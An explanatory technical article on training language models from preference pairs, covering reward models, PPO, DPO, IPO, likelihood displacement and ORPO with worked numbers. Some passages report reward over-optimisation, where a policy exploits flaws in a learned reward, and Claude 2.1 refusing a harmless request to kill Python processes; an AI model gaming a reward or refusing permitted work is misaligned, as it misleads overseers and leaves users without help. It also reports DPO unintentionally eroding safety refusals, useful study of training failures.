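# Training language models on preferences without a separate reward model, and combining several reward signals

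## Preference pairs, reward models and the standard pipeline

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers train the model on comparisons rather than on texts to imitate. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training makes answers like that one more probable. Researchers first used the idea on simulated robots and Atari games. It became widely known through ChatGPT, whose makers credited it in their announcement.

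The standard procedure has three stages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe them for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. They first trained the model on answers people had written. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce more answers that the reward model scored highly. The last two stages make up the reward-model pipeline. Since 2023, developers have also had direct methods, which use people's comparisons of answers directly in the language model's training loss and need no reward model.

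Preference training is now one of several training stages. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised since) describes 2026 recipes that also include reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It also describes some that train a set of specialist models and then merge their skills into one model.

### The probability of a response

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these:

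$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the usual name for the model in training when we treat it as a probability distribution over responses. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has a probability of 0.1. These products shrink quickly as responses get longer. Two hundred tokens at 0.9 each give less than one in a billion, so in practice programmers add logarithms instead of multiplying. Some methods also divide the sum by the number of tokens, which amounts to using the geometric mean of the token probabilities (0.9 in the long example). This often makes training more stable, though Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues point out in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026) that the result is no longer strictly a probability.

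Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given example responses. Its loss for a prompt $x and example response $y$ is $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$. Developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to answer users' questions rather than write them. In Lambert's example, a model that receives "What is the capital of France?" before SFT may carry on with more questions about capitals, because that is a plausible continuation of the text. After SFT, it replies with Paris. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for their project and used about 13,000 prompts for SFT.

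SFT trains the model to make every token in an example more likely, with equal weight regardless of quality, and its loss doesn't include a worse response for the model to avoid. Comparisons between responses add that information.

### From comparisons to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, one labelled chosen ($y_w$) and the other rejected ($y_l$). Labellers can produce many pairs at once by ranking several responses. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. The labels are noisy. Their labellers agreed with each other on which response was better only about 73% of the time.

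To turn such labels into a score, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. The zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary because the probability depends only on the difference, so rewards of 5 and 4 give the same probability as rewards of 1 and 0.

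A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers fit it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. With a margin of 1 the loss is 0.31. If the model has the two responses the wrong way round, with a margin of −1, the loss is 1.31, and the correction is correspondingly stronger. Suppose 73 of 100 labellers prefer the first of two responses. The average loss is then lowest at a difference of about 1, where the predicted probability is also 0.73. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the fitting in just these terms: training adjusts the predicted win probabilities until they match the win rates in the human data.

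Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of labellers whose choices were not in the training data with 69.6%. The labellers agreed with one another at a similar rate, so there was little room to improve.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two ways the Bradley-Terry assumption can fail. First, preferences can be circular. If someone prefers A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone and C to A for its brevity, no set of single scores can reproduce all three choices. Second, labellers can want different things, and pairwise labels alone do not reveal which groups of labellers the data contain. Both problems arise because one number has to stand for several qualities. Dropping the reward model does not by itself solve them, since many direct methods, including the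 best known, rest on the same assumption.

### Optimising the policy against the reward

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to make the policy produce responses that score highly. The standard objective adds a restraint:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

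Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here, one can estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for each response and the reference model's. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it becomes large when the policy often produces responses that are very improbable under the reference model.

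To see what the penalty does, suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and a prompt has only two possible responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0, each given a probability of 0.5 by the reference model. A policy identical to the reference model has an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty. A policy that always answers A has a reward of 1 but a divergence of 0.69, so its total after the penalty is about 0.65. The best policy gives A a probability of about 0.88 and keeps the rest on B, for a total of 0.72. Without the penalty, always answering A would be best. Raheja and Pochhi state that, in general, when $\beta$ is zero the optimum puts all probability on the single top-scoring response, and whatever a minority of labellers preferred disappears.

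The reward is only an estimate of what people want, made from a finite set of comparisons, and hard optimisation finds the places where the estimate is wrong. Lambert's examples of the results include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer. This is called over-optimisation, and Lambert recounts an Anthropic experiment that measured it. The team split its preference data in two and trained a reward model on each half, then optimised policies against the first model and scored them with both. The two scores rose together at first, but after roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes another set-up for such studies, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces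 the human labellers. Lambert regards over-optimisation as unavoidable wherever the reward is a learned model. The KL penalty limits the problem by keeping the policy's outputs similar to text the reward model was trained on, but does not remove it.

Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this stage. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the KL penalty is subtracted from the score token by token. Another network, the value model, estimates at each point in a response what score to expect. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to a higher score than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to a lower one. It also limits the size of these changes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that the algorithm calculates the ratio of each token's new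 probability to its probability when the policy wrote the response. Once that ratio has moved outside a narrow band around 1 (from 0.8 to 1.2, say) in the direction that the update favours, the token stops contributing to the update. The policy then writes new responses and the cycle repeats. PPO is a form of online training because it learns from responses that the current policy has just produced, whereas offline training uses a fixed set.

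The procedure keeps four networks in memory: the policy and the value model, which are trained, and the reference model and the reward model, which stay frozen. All four can be large language models. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of only 6 billion parameters even with their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a larger one could be unstable. Later reinforcement-learning algorithms drop the value model by comparing each response with others to the same prompt. Direct methods also drop the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only the policy and the reference model, and odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) needs only the policy.

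Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time, and the reinforcement-learning stage improved on SFT alone. That stage also lowered performance on some public language benchmarks, but Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced the loss by mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text. Any method that leaves out the reward model has to be judged against these results as well as on the memory it saves.

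### When one response is more helpful and the other safer

Up to this point, each response has had one score. Suppose a user asks how many sleeping tablets his father can take in one night. Response A gives a dose, while response B tells him to call a pharmacist instead. To pick the better response, a labeller must decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety, and the label records the choice but not the reason. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty. They had labellers put helpfulness first in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because they said those were what they really cared about.

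The alternative is to keep the reward signals apart. A reward signal is any measure by which one can score or compare responses, such as a helpfulness rating, a safety label, or a check that a sum comes out right. Say that a helpfulness model gives A a 3 and B a 1, and a safety model gives A a 1 and B a 4. Linear scalarisation combines the two into one number by a weighted sum:

$$r_w(x,y)=w\,r_{\text{help}}(x,y)+(1-w)\,r_{\text{safe}}(x,y)$$

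With $w=0.8$, A scores 2.6 and B scores 1.6. The difference is 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model A is preferred with probability 0.73. With $w=0.4$, the scores are 1.8 and 2.8, and B is preferred with the same probability. The two responses tie at $w=0.6$. The responses are the same in all three cases, so which one is preferred depends on the weight, which somebody has to choose.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict similarly in real data. Anthropic's researchers collected separate sets of comparisons for each. According to Wang and colleagues, a reward model trained on either set alone did worse than chance on the other. A single model trained on both sets learned both well, so the conflict does not by itself force developers to keep two networks, but it does make the balance between the two goals important. Lambert recalls that Claude 2.1 apologised and declined to help with "harming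 processes" when a user asked how to kill all Python processes on a server. He adds that system prompts contributed to such refusals, and that the balance developers aim for shapes them more than the training algorithm does.

The Pareto front describes the choice without fixing a weight. It is the set of policies that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. In the example, a policy that always answers A averages 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and one that always answers B averages 1 and 4, so neither is better on both. If there is also a response C, a muddled half-answer that scores 1 on each, a policy that sometimes gives C is not on the front, because giving A instead would make it more helpful and no less safe. Developers can look for points on the front by training with different weights, but exploring it with weighted sums has limits, which matter for the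 multi-objective version of DPO.

The following sections cover what developers gain and lose when they train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. They also cover how each approach handles several signals when those signals favor different responses.

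## Direct preference optimisation: a reward expressed through the policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same KL-penalised objective as the reward-model pipeline. PPO works towards this objective by sampling responses and adjusting the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, instead used a known formula for the policy that maximises it. They rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fitted that reward to preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. This fitting trains the language model itself, so no second stage is needed.

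### From the objective to the loss

Take a single prompt and suppose for now that the reward $r$ is known. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ and putting everything under one logarithm gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

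The numerator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimal policy. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give the full proof in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

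In the earlier example, responses A and B were equally likely, their rewards were 1 and 0, and $\beta$ was 0.5. The formula multiplies A's probability by $e^{2}$ and leaves B's unchanged, giving 3.69 and 0.5. Dividing A's value by their sum, 4.19, gives the probability of 0.88 quoted before.

With two responses the sum is easy. A real model has a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 tokens, and there are about $10^{940}$ possible responses of 200 tokens, so nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ exactly. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the formula for the reward:

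$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The unknown term depends on the prompt but not on the response. Under the Bradley-Terry model only the difference between two rewards matters, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears twice and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can read off the two models. Putting the policy in training, $\pi$, in the place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for one pair:

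$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the separate network's score replaced by the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. DPO works "without a reward model" only in the sense that it trains no separate reward network. It still fits a reward to the same pairs, under the same assumption about preferences.

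The substitution loses little information. In the example, the implicit rewards of the best policy are 0.28 for A and −0.72 for B, where the original rewards were 1 and 0. Both are lower by 0.72, so the difference is still 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, in general, rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. They also prove that every such family of rewards has a member that some policy can express as an implicit reward.

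### One pair in numbers

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that, after some training, the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen response is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was before training, and the rejected one is about a twentieth as likely. Multiplying the log ratios by $\beta$ gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(0.5)=0.62$, and the loss is $-\log 0.62=0.47$. Before training, when the policy and reference model are identical, every pair has a margin of 0, a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

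Although a factor of 7.4 seems large for such an uncertain prediction, it requires only a 1% increase in the probability of each token over a 200-token response.

### Which pairs get the largest updates

The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does with a pair:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

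The bracket gives the direction of the step, towards a higher log-probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 for an untouched pair and 0.38 for the pair above. A pair with a margin of 4 has a weight of 0.02 and hardly moves the model. A pair that the implicit reward ranks the wrong way round, with a margin of −2, has a weight of 0.88, so the largest updates come from the pairs that the policy currently gets most wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. The weight is a drawback when labels are noisy, because a mislabelled pair looks the same as one that the policy has yet to learn.

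"Wrong" here is relative to the reference model. A pair has a positive margin when training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, even if the policy is still more likely to write the rejected one.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes Bradley-Terry preferences when it subtracts one reward from another. If every response has a score, the log-odds of the preferences must add up. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states this condition in terms of triangles: the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each a log-odds of 1, they must choose A over C 88% of the time, a log-odds of 2. If they do so only 73% of the time, no set of scores fits, even though nobody's ordering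 is inconsistent. The fit is worse for a true cycle, where each response beats the next 73% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit is then three equal scores, and the policy stays at the reference model.

Wills and colleagues show that a bigger network cannot remove this error. Going back to a separate reward model wouldn't help either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the reward-model pipeline has the same optimum as DPO even when preferences violate Bradley-Terry, provided a best-fitting reward exists.

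The derivation also assumes that the policy can become any distribution. A real network can represent only a limited set of distributions, which may not include $\pi^*$. Wills and colleagues point to work by Gopalan and others (2026) in which the preferences follow Bradley-Terry perfectly, yet a restricted policy class keeps DPO from representing the reward behind them. The policy that best fits the preference pairs may then not be the one that earns the highest reward. More capacity can fix this problem, so Wills and colleagues treat it separately from the cycles.

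Finally, the pairs have to cover the responses that matter. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, that are equally likely under the reference model, while the dataset compares only A with B. The loss then depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. If the best fit is a ratio of 2 to 1, the probabilities (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) fit equally well. Their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.04 and 0.94, but the DPO loss has no separate term that penalises the larger divergence. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example with infinitely many solutions. Reinforcement learning would at least sample C and calculate its reward and KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the pairs from the reference model or, where that isn't possible, first training the reference model on the chosen responses.

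### Labels that never disagree

Most preference datasets hold one label per pair, so the chosen response wins 100% of the time in the data. Under Bradley-Terry, a certain win requires an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.47 at a margin of 0.5 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and never reaches a minimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the optimal policy for such data gives the rejected response a probability of zero, no matter how strong a penalty $\beta$ sets.

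This can happen even when the true preference isn't certain. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labellers will all choose it about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think the reward-model pipeline is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which stops it from outputting the enormous rewards that the labels imply. The KL penalty can then balance the finite reward. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

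Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). They first write a general objective that maximises some increasing function of the preference probability, minus the KL penalty. With the log-odds as that function, and Bradley-Terry preferences, it has the same optimum as DPO and the pipeline. The log-odds go to infinity as a probability approaches 1. IPO uses the probability itself, which stops at 1, and the result is a squared loss:

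$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the IPO target for the gap between the two log-ratios is 5. The pair in the worked example has a gap of 5, so its IPO loss is zero and IPO would leave the gap unchanged, whereas DPO would keep widening it. At a gap of 8, the IPO loss would be 9 and training would reduce the gap towards 5.

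Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on toy problems with three possible actions and no text. When the data ranked the actions in a clear order, DPO converged on the top action at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed near the reference when the penalty was strong. These results confirm the mathematics but are little evidence of how far a language model gets towards the extreme before its developers stop training. The researchers left language models to later work.

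A drawback of IPO is that it uses the same target for every pair. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), this strengthens the training signal on pairs where the responses are nearly as good as each other and weakens it where one is clearly better. The target is also relative to the reference model, which may have strongly favoured the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports large biases of this kind, which IPO's target has to exceed before the policy ranks the pair correctly. For example, if the reference model makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one and the target is 5, the IPO loss reaches zero while the rejected response is still about 7 times as likely.

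### When the chosen response becomes less likely

IPO does nothing about a separate fault. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that both losses control the ratio between the two responses without keeping either one's probability close to its reference value. A gap of 5 can come from +2 and −3, as above, or from −1 and −6. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 5% and the rejected one 20%:

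| | Reference model | Log-ratios +2 and −3 | Log-ratios −1 and −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 5% | 36.9% | 1.8% |
| Rejected response | 20% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| All other responses | 75% | 62.1% | 98.1% |
| DPO loss at $\beta=0.1$ | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The two trained policies have the same loss, but in the last column the chosen response's probability has fallen by almost two thirds, and nearly everything the model writes is text that no labeller compared. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement, meaning that the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls during training along with the loss. They count the displacement as benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and as catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

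To rule out complications, the researchers trained on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. After SFT on the chosen answers, they ran DPO with pairs such as "No" preferred over "Never". In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and forms of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. With "Sure" preferred over "Yes", Llama-3-8B's probability for "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. When the two answers were opposites, the chosen answer could lose just as much probability, but the lost probability went mostly to variants of the same word, such as "yes" without the capital.

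They explain this geometrically. A language model represents the text so far as a vector and scores each candidate token by how well the token's vector lines up with it. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The subtraction removes what the two words share, above all their negative meaning. The remaining vector may point away from negation altogether, and tokens that lie in that direction then score higher.

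For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that they call the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ standing for the sums of the model's internal vectors over the chosen and the rejected response, it is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

They sorted UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, though in low-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these changes.

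In the most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests. They had each model write two responses to each unsafe prompt, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, so they used a reward model to pick the better one. On the training prompts, DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drop on held-out prompts was similar. The data contained no competing reward for helpfulness.

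Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term on the chosen responses also prevented it, though refusals rose less than with filtering. ORPO builds such a term into its loss. Displacement also appeared with IPO. It is less clear how often displacement matters outside such a set-up. Razin and colleagues accept that it is probably harmless in much ordinary instruction tuning, where DPO has worked well. But any developer who samples both responses from an already well-trained model will collect many near-identical pairs.

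Wills and colleagues reach the same limit through theory. In their analysis, a low DPO loss guarantees that the policy has usually raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. They state explicitly that this does not establish that the model's own responses have improved.

### What beta controls

In the derivation, $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, so the usual advice is that a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference policy. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, argues that $\beta$ has two roles in the loss and that they can conflict.

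One role of $\beta$ is to determine how strongly a gap between the log-ratios predicts a preference. A gap of 5 means a 62% preference when $\beta$ is 0.1 and a 92% preference when $\beta$ is 0.5. To predict that 73% of people prefer the chosen response, the policy needs a gap of 10 at $\beta=0.1$ but only 2 at $\beta=0.5$, so in this role a smaller $\beta$ requires more movement. Kruzhilov describes $\beta$ as an inverse noise scale, because when it is small, even a wide gap is weak evidence of what a labeller will choose.

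$\beta$ also sets the size of the training steps, because it multiplies the gradient. At the start of training, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is $-\beta/2$, so dividing $\beta$ by ten makes the first step ten times smaller unless the developer also raises the learning rate. Most related losses have the same factor, including those of the later methods SimPO and KTO.

Together the two roles make the outcome rise and then fall. Kruzhilov assumes that training effectively stops once the derivative drops below some small tolerance $t$, which gives a final gap of

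$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{t}-1\right)\qquad\text{for }\beta>2t$$

When $\beta$ is below $2t$, the policy stays at the reference model. The gap between the two is widest near $\beta=4.6\,t$ and narrows at larger values. In an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained at a fixed learning rate on HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, the final KL divergence per token was 0.83 at $\beta=0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta=0.01$. At the smallest value, $\beta=0.0005$, the policy hardly moved from the reference model.

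These values are far below the range of 0.05 to 5 that Rafailov and colleagues tried in their sentiment experiment. The training used plain gradient descent, where the step is proportional to the gradient. The more common Adam optimisers rescale each step by the size of recent gradients, which cancels much of the effect until $\beta$ is very small. Kruzhilov also trained only small add-on matrices rather than whole models. The size of the effect in a typical DPO run is therefore uncertain, although the factor in the gradient follows from the algebra.

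The loss depends on $\beta$ and the gap only through their product, so halving $\beta$ and doubling the gap leaves it unchanged. Kruzhilov trained two models on UltraFeedback, one with $\beta=0.01$ and the other with $\beta=0.02$ and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3 and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of instruction following, by about 14 percentage points. Choosing $\beta$ by the lowest validation loss would have missed these differences. He proposes dividing the loss by $\beta$ and subtracting a constant, which preserves the optimum and removes the factor of $\beta$ that multiplies the gradient. Under plain gradient descent, retuning the learning rate could produce the same models. Kruzhilov doesn't claim that his change improves the models, only that it keeps loss curves comparable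 across values of $\beta$.

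## Odds-ratio preference optimisation: one loss and one model

DPO normally follows a separate SFT stage. Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO; Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) merges the two stages. It trains a pretrained model directly on preference pairs, using an SFT loss on the chosen response plus a penalty that compares the two responses. It uses neither a reward model nor a reference model.

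### Why SFT also raises rejected responses

The method began with an observation about SFT. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose along with those of the chosen ones, and some rejected responses ended up more probable than their chosen counterparts.

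The SFT loss depends only on the probabilities of the example's own tokens. Raising those must lower the probabilities of other tokens at the same positions, but the loss doesn't specify which ones. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt in the same dialogue format, so much of what makes the chosen response more likely also makes the rejected one more likely. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) reports the same effect in models trained to solve maths problems, where SFT on correct solutions alone also gave lower accuracy than a loss that combined DPO with an SFT term. One hypothesis in the paper is that training has to include the rejected solutions, because otherwise their probability rises too.

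Earlier researchers added penalties to SFT for narrower faults, such as repetition, by lowering the probability of tokens the model had just used. That approach needs a list of unwanted tokens, whereas ORPO uses the rejected response.

### The loss

ORPO scores a response by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and then converts this into odds:

$$P(y\mid x)=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)^{1/|y|},\qquad \mathrm{odds}(y\mid x)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{1-P(y\mid x)}$$

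The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=\underbrace{-\log P(y_w\mid x)}_{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\left[-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]}_{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}}}$$

The first term is the usual SFT loss, divided by the number of tokens. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, has the same form as the DPO loss, with the log odds as the implicit reward and the log of the odds ratio as the margin.

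Suppose that $P$ is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one. The odds are 1 and 0.667, the odds ratio is 1.5 and its logarithm is 0.405. Since $\sigma(0.405)=0.6$, the penalty is $-\log 0.6=0.51$. The SFT loss is $-\log 0.5=0.69$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the penalty adds 0.05, for a total loss of 0.74. If the two probabilities were swapped, the penalty before weighting would be 0.92.

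Unlike DPO's margin, ORPO's depends only on the current policy. It is positive exactly when the chosen response has the higher average token probability.

Hong and colleagues interpret odds of $k$ as meaning that the model is $k$ times more likely to generate the response than not to generate it. This is incorrect because $P$ is a per-token average, not the probability of the whole response. A 20-token response with $P=0.5$ has odds of 1, which would ordinarily mean an even chance, but the model would generate it about once in a million attempts. If both responses in the example have 20 tokens, the chosen one is 87 times as likely as the rejected one, not 1.5 times. If the rejected response has only 10 tokens, it is about 110 times as likely as the chosen one, even though the odds ratio still favours the chosen one by 1.5. The averaging is deliberate, since otherwise a long response would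 score badly just for being long, but it means that the odds are a score with a convenient mathematical form, not odds in the ordinary sense.

The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) wrongly defines the odds in ORPO as one response's probability divided by the other's. Hong and colleagues argued against using that ratio, which is 1.25 for the averaged probabilities in the example. The survey also calls ORPO "potentially less flexible" for combining several reward signals. ORPO takes only one label per pair, but so does DPO. ORPO's weight $\lambda$ balances imitation against comparison, not separate goals such as helpfulness and safety.

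### The gradient

For a single response, the gradient of the log odds is

$$\nabla\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\nabla\log P+\frac{P}{1-P}\,\nabla\log P=\frac{\nabla\log P}{1-P}$$

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. Writing $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the two averages, and $\mathrm{OR}$ for the odds ratio, gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}}=-\delta\left[\frac{\nabla\log P_w}{1-P_w}-\frac{\nabla\log P_l}{1-P_l}\right],\qquad \delta=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{OR}}$$

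Training moves against the gradient, so it makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Hong and colleagues omit the formula's leading minus sign, both in their March 2024 preprint and in the version published that November, because their derivation starts from $\log\sigma$ instead of the loss, $-\log\sigma$. Moving against the printed gradient would train the model to prefer rejected responses. Their loss has the right sign, though, and training software normally differentiates the loss automatically, so the error should not have affected the experiments.

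The weight $\delta$ works like the one in DPO's gradient, and is 0.4 in the example.

The factor $1/(1-P)$, which has no counterpart in DPO, grows with $P$, from 1.1 at $P=0.1$ to 2 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. Hong and colleagues wrote in the preprint that it amplifies the gradient when $P$ is low, but changed "low" to "high" in the published version. They also write that the factor speeds up learning of the chosen response as its probability rises. That doesn't follow from the factor alone, because $\delta$ shrinks at the same time. With the rejected response's probability held at 0.4, raising the chosen one's from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the factor by five but cuts $\delta$ from 0.4 to 0.07, so their product falls slightly, from 0.80 to 0.69. The product rises only if $P_l$ is above 0.5, and the averages in the paper's training plots appear to stay below that.

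The SFT term pushes up $\log P_w$ with a strength of 1. In the example, with $\lambda=0.1$, the odds-ratio term adds 0.08 to this and pushes down $\log P_l$ with a strength of 0.067. At this setting, ORPO is mostly SFT, because it pushes the chosen response up about 16 times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down.

### Odds or probabilities

A simpler penalty would put the probability ratio $P_w/P_l$ inside the same function. Hong and colleagues think this would be too harsh during SFT, when the model has not yet adapted to the kind of text it is learning to write. Sharply lowering the probability of rejected responses could suppress tokens the model needs, which can lead to degenerate text.

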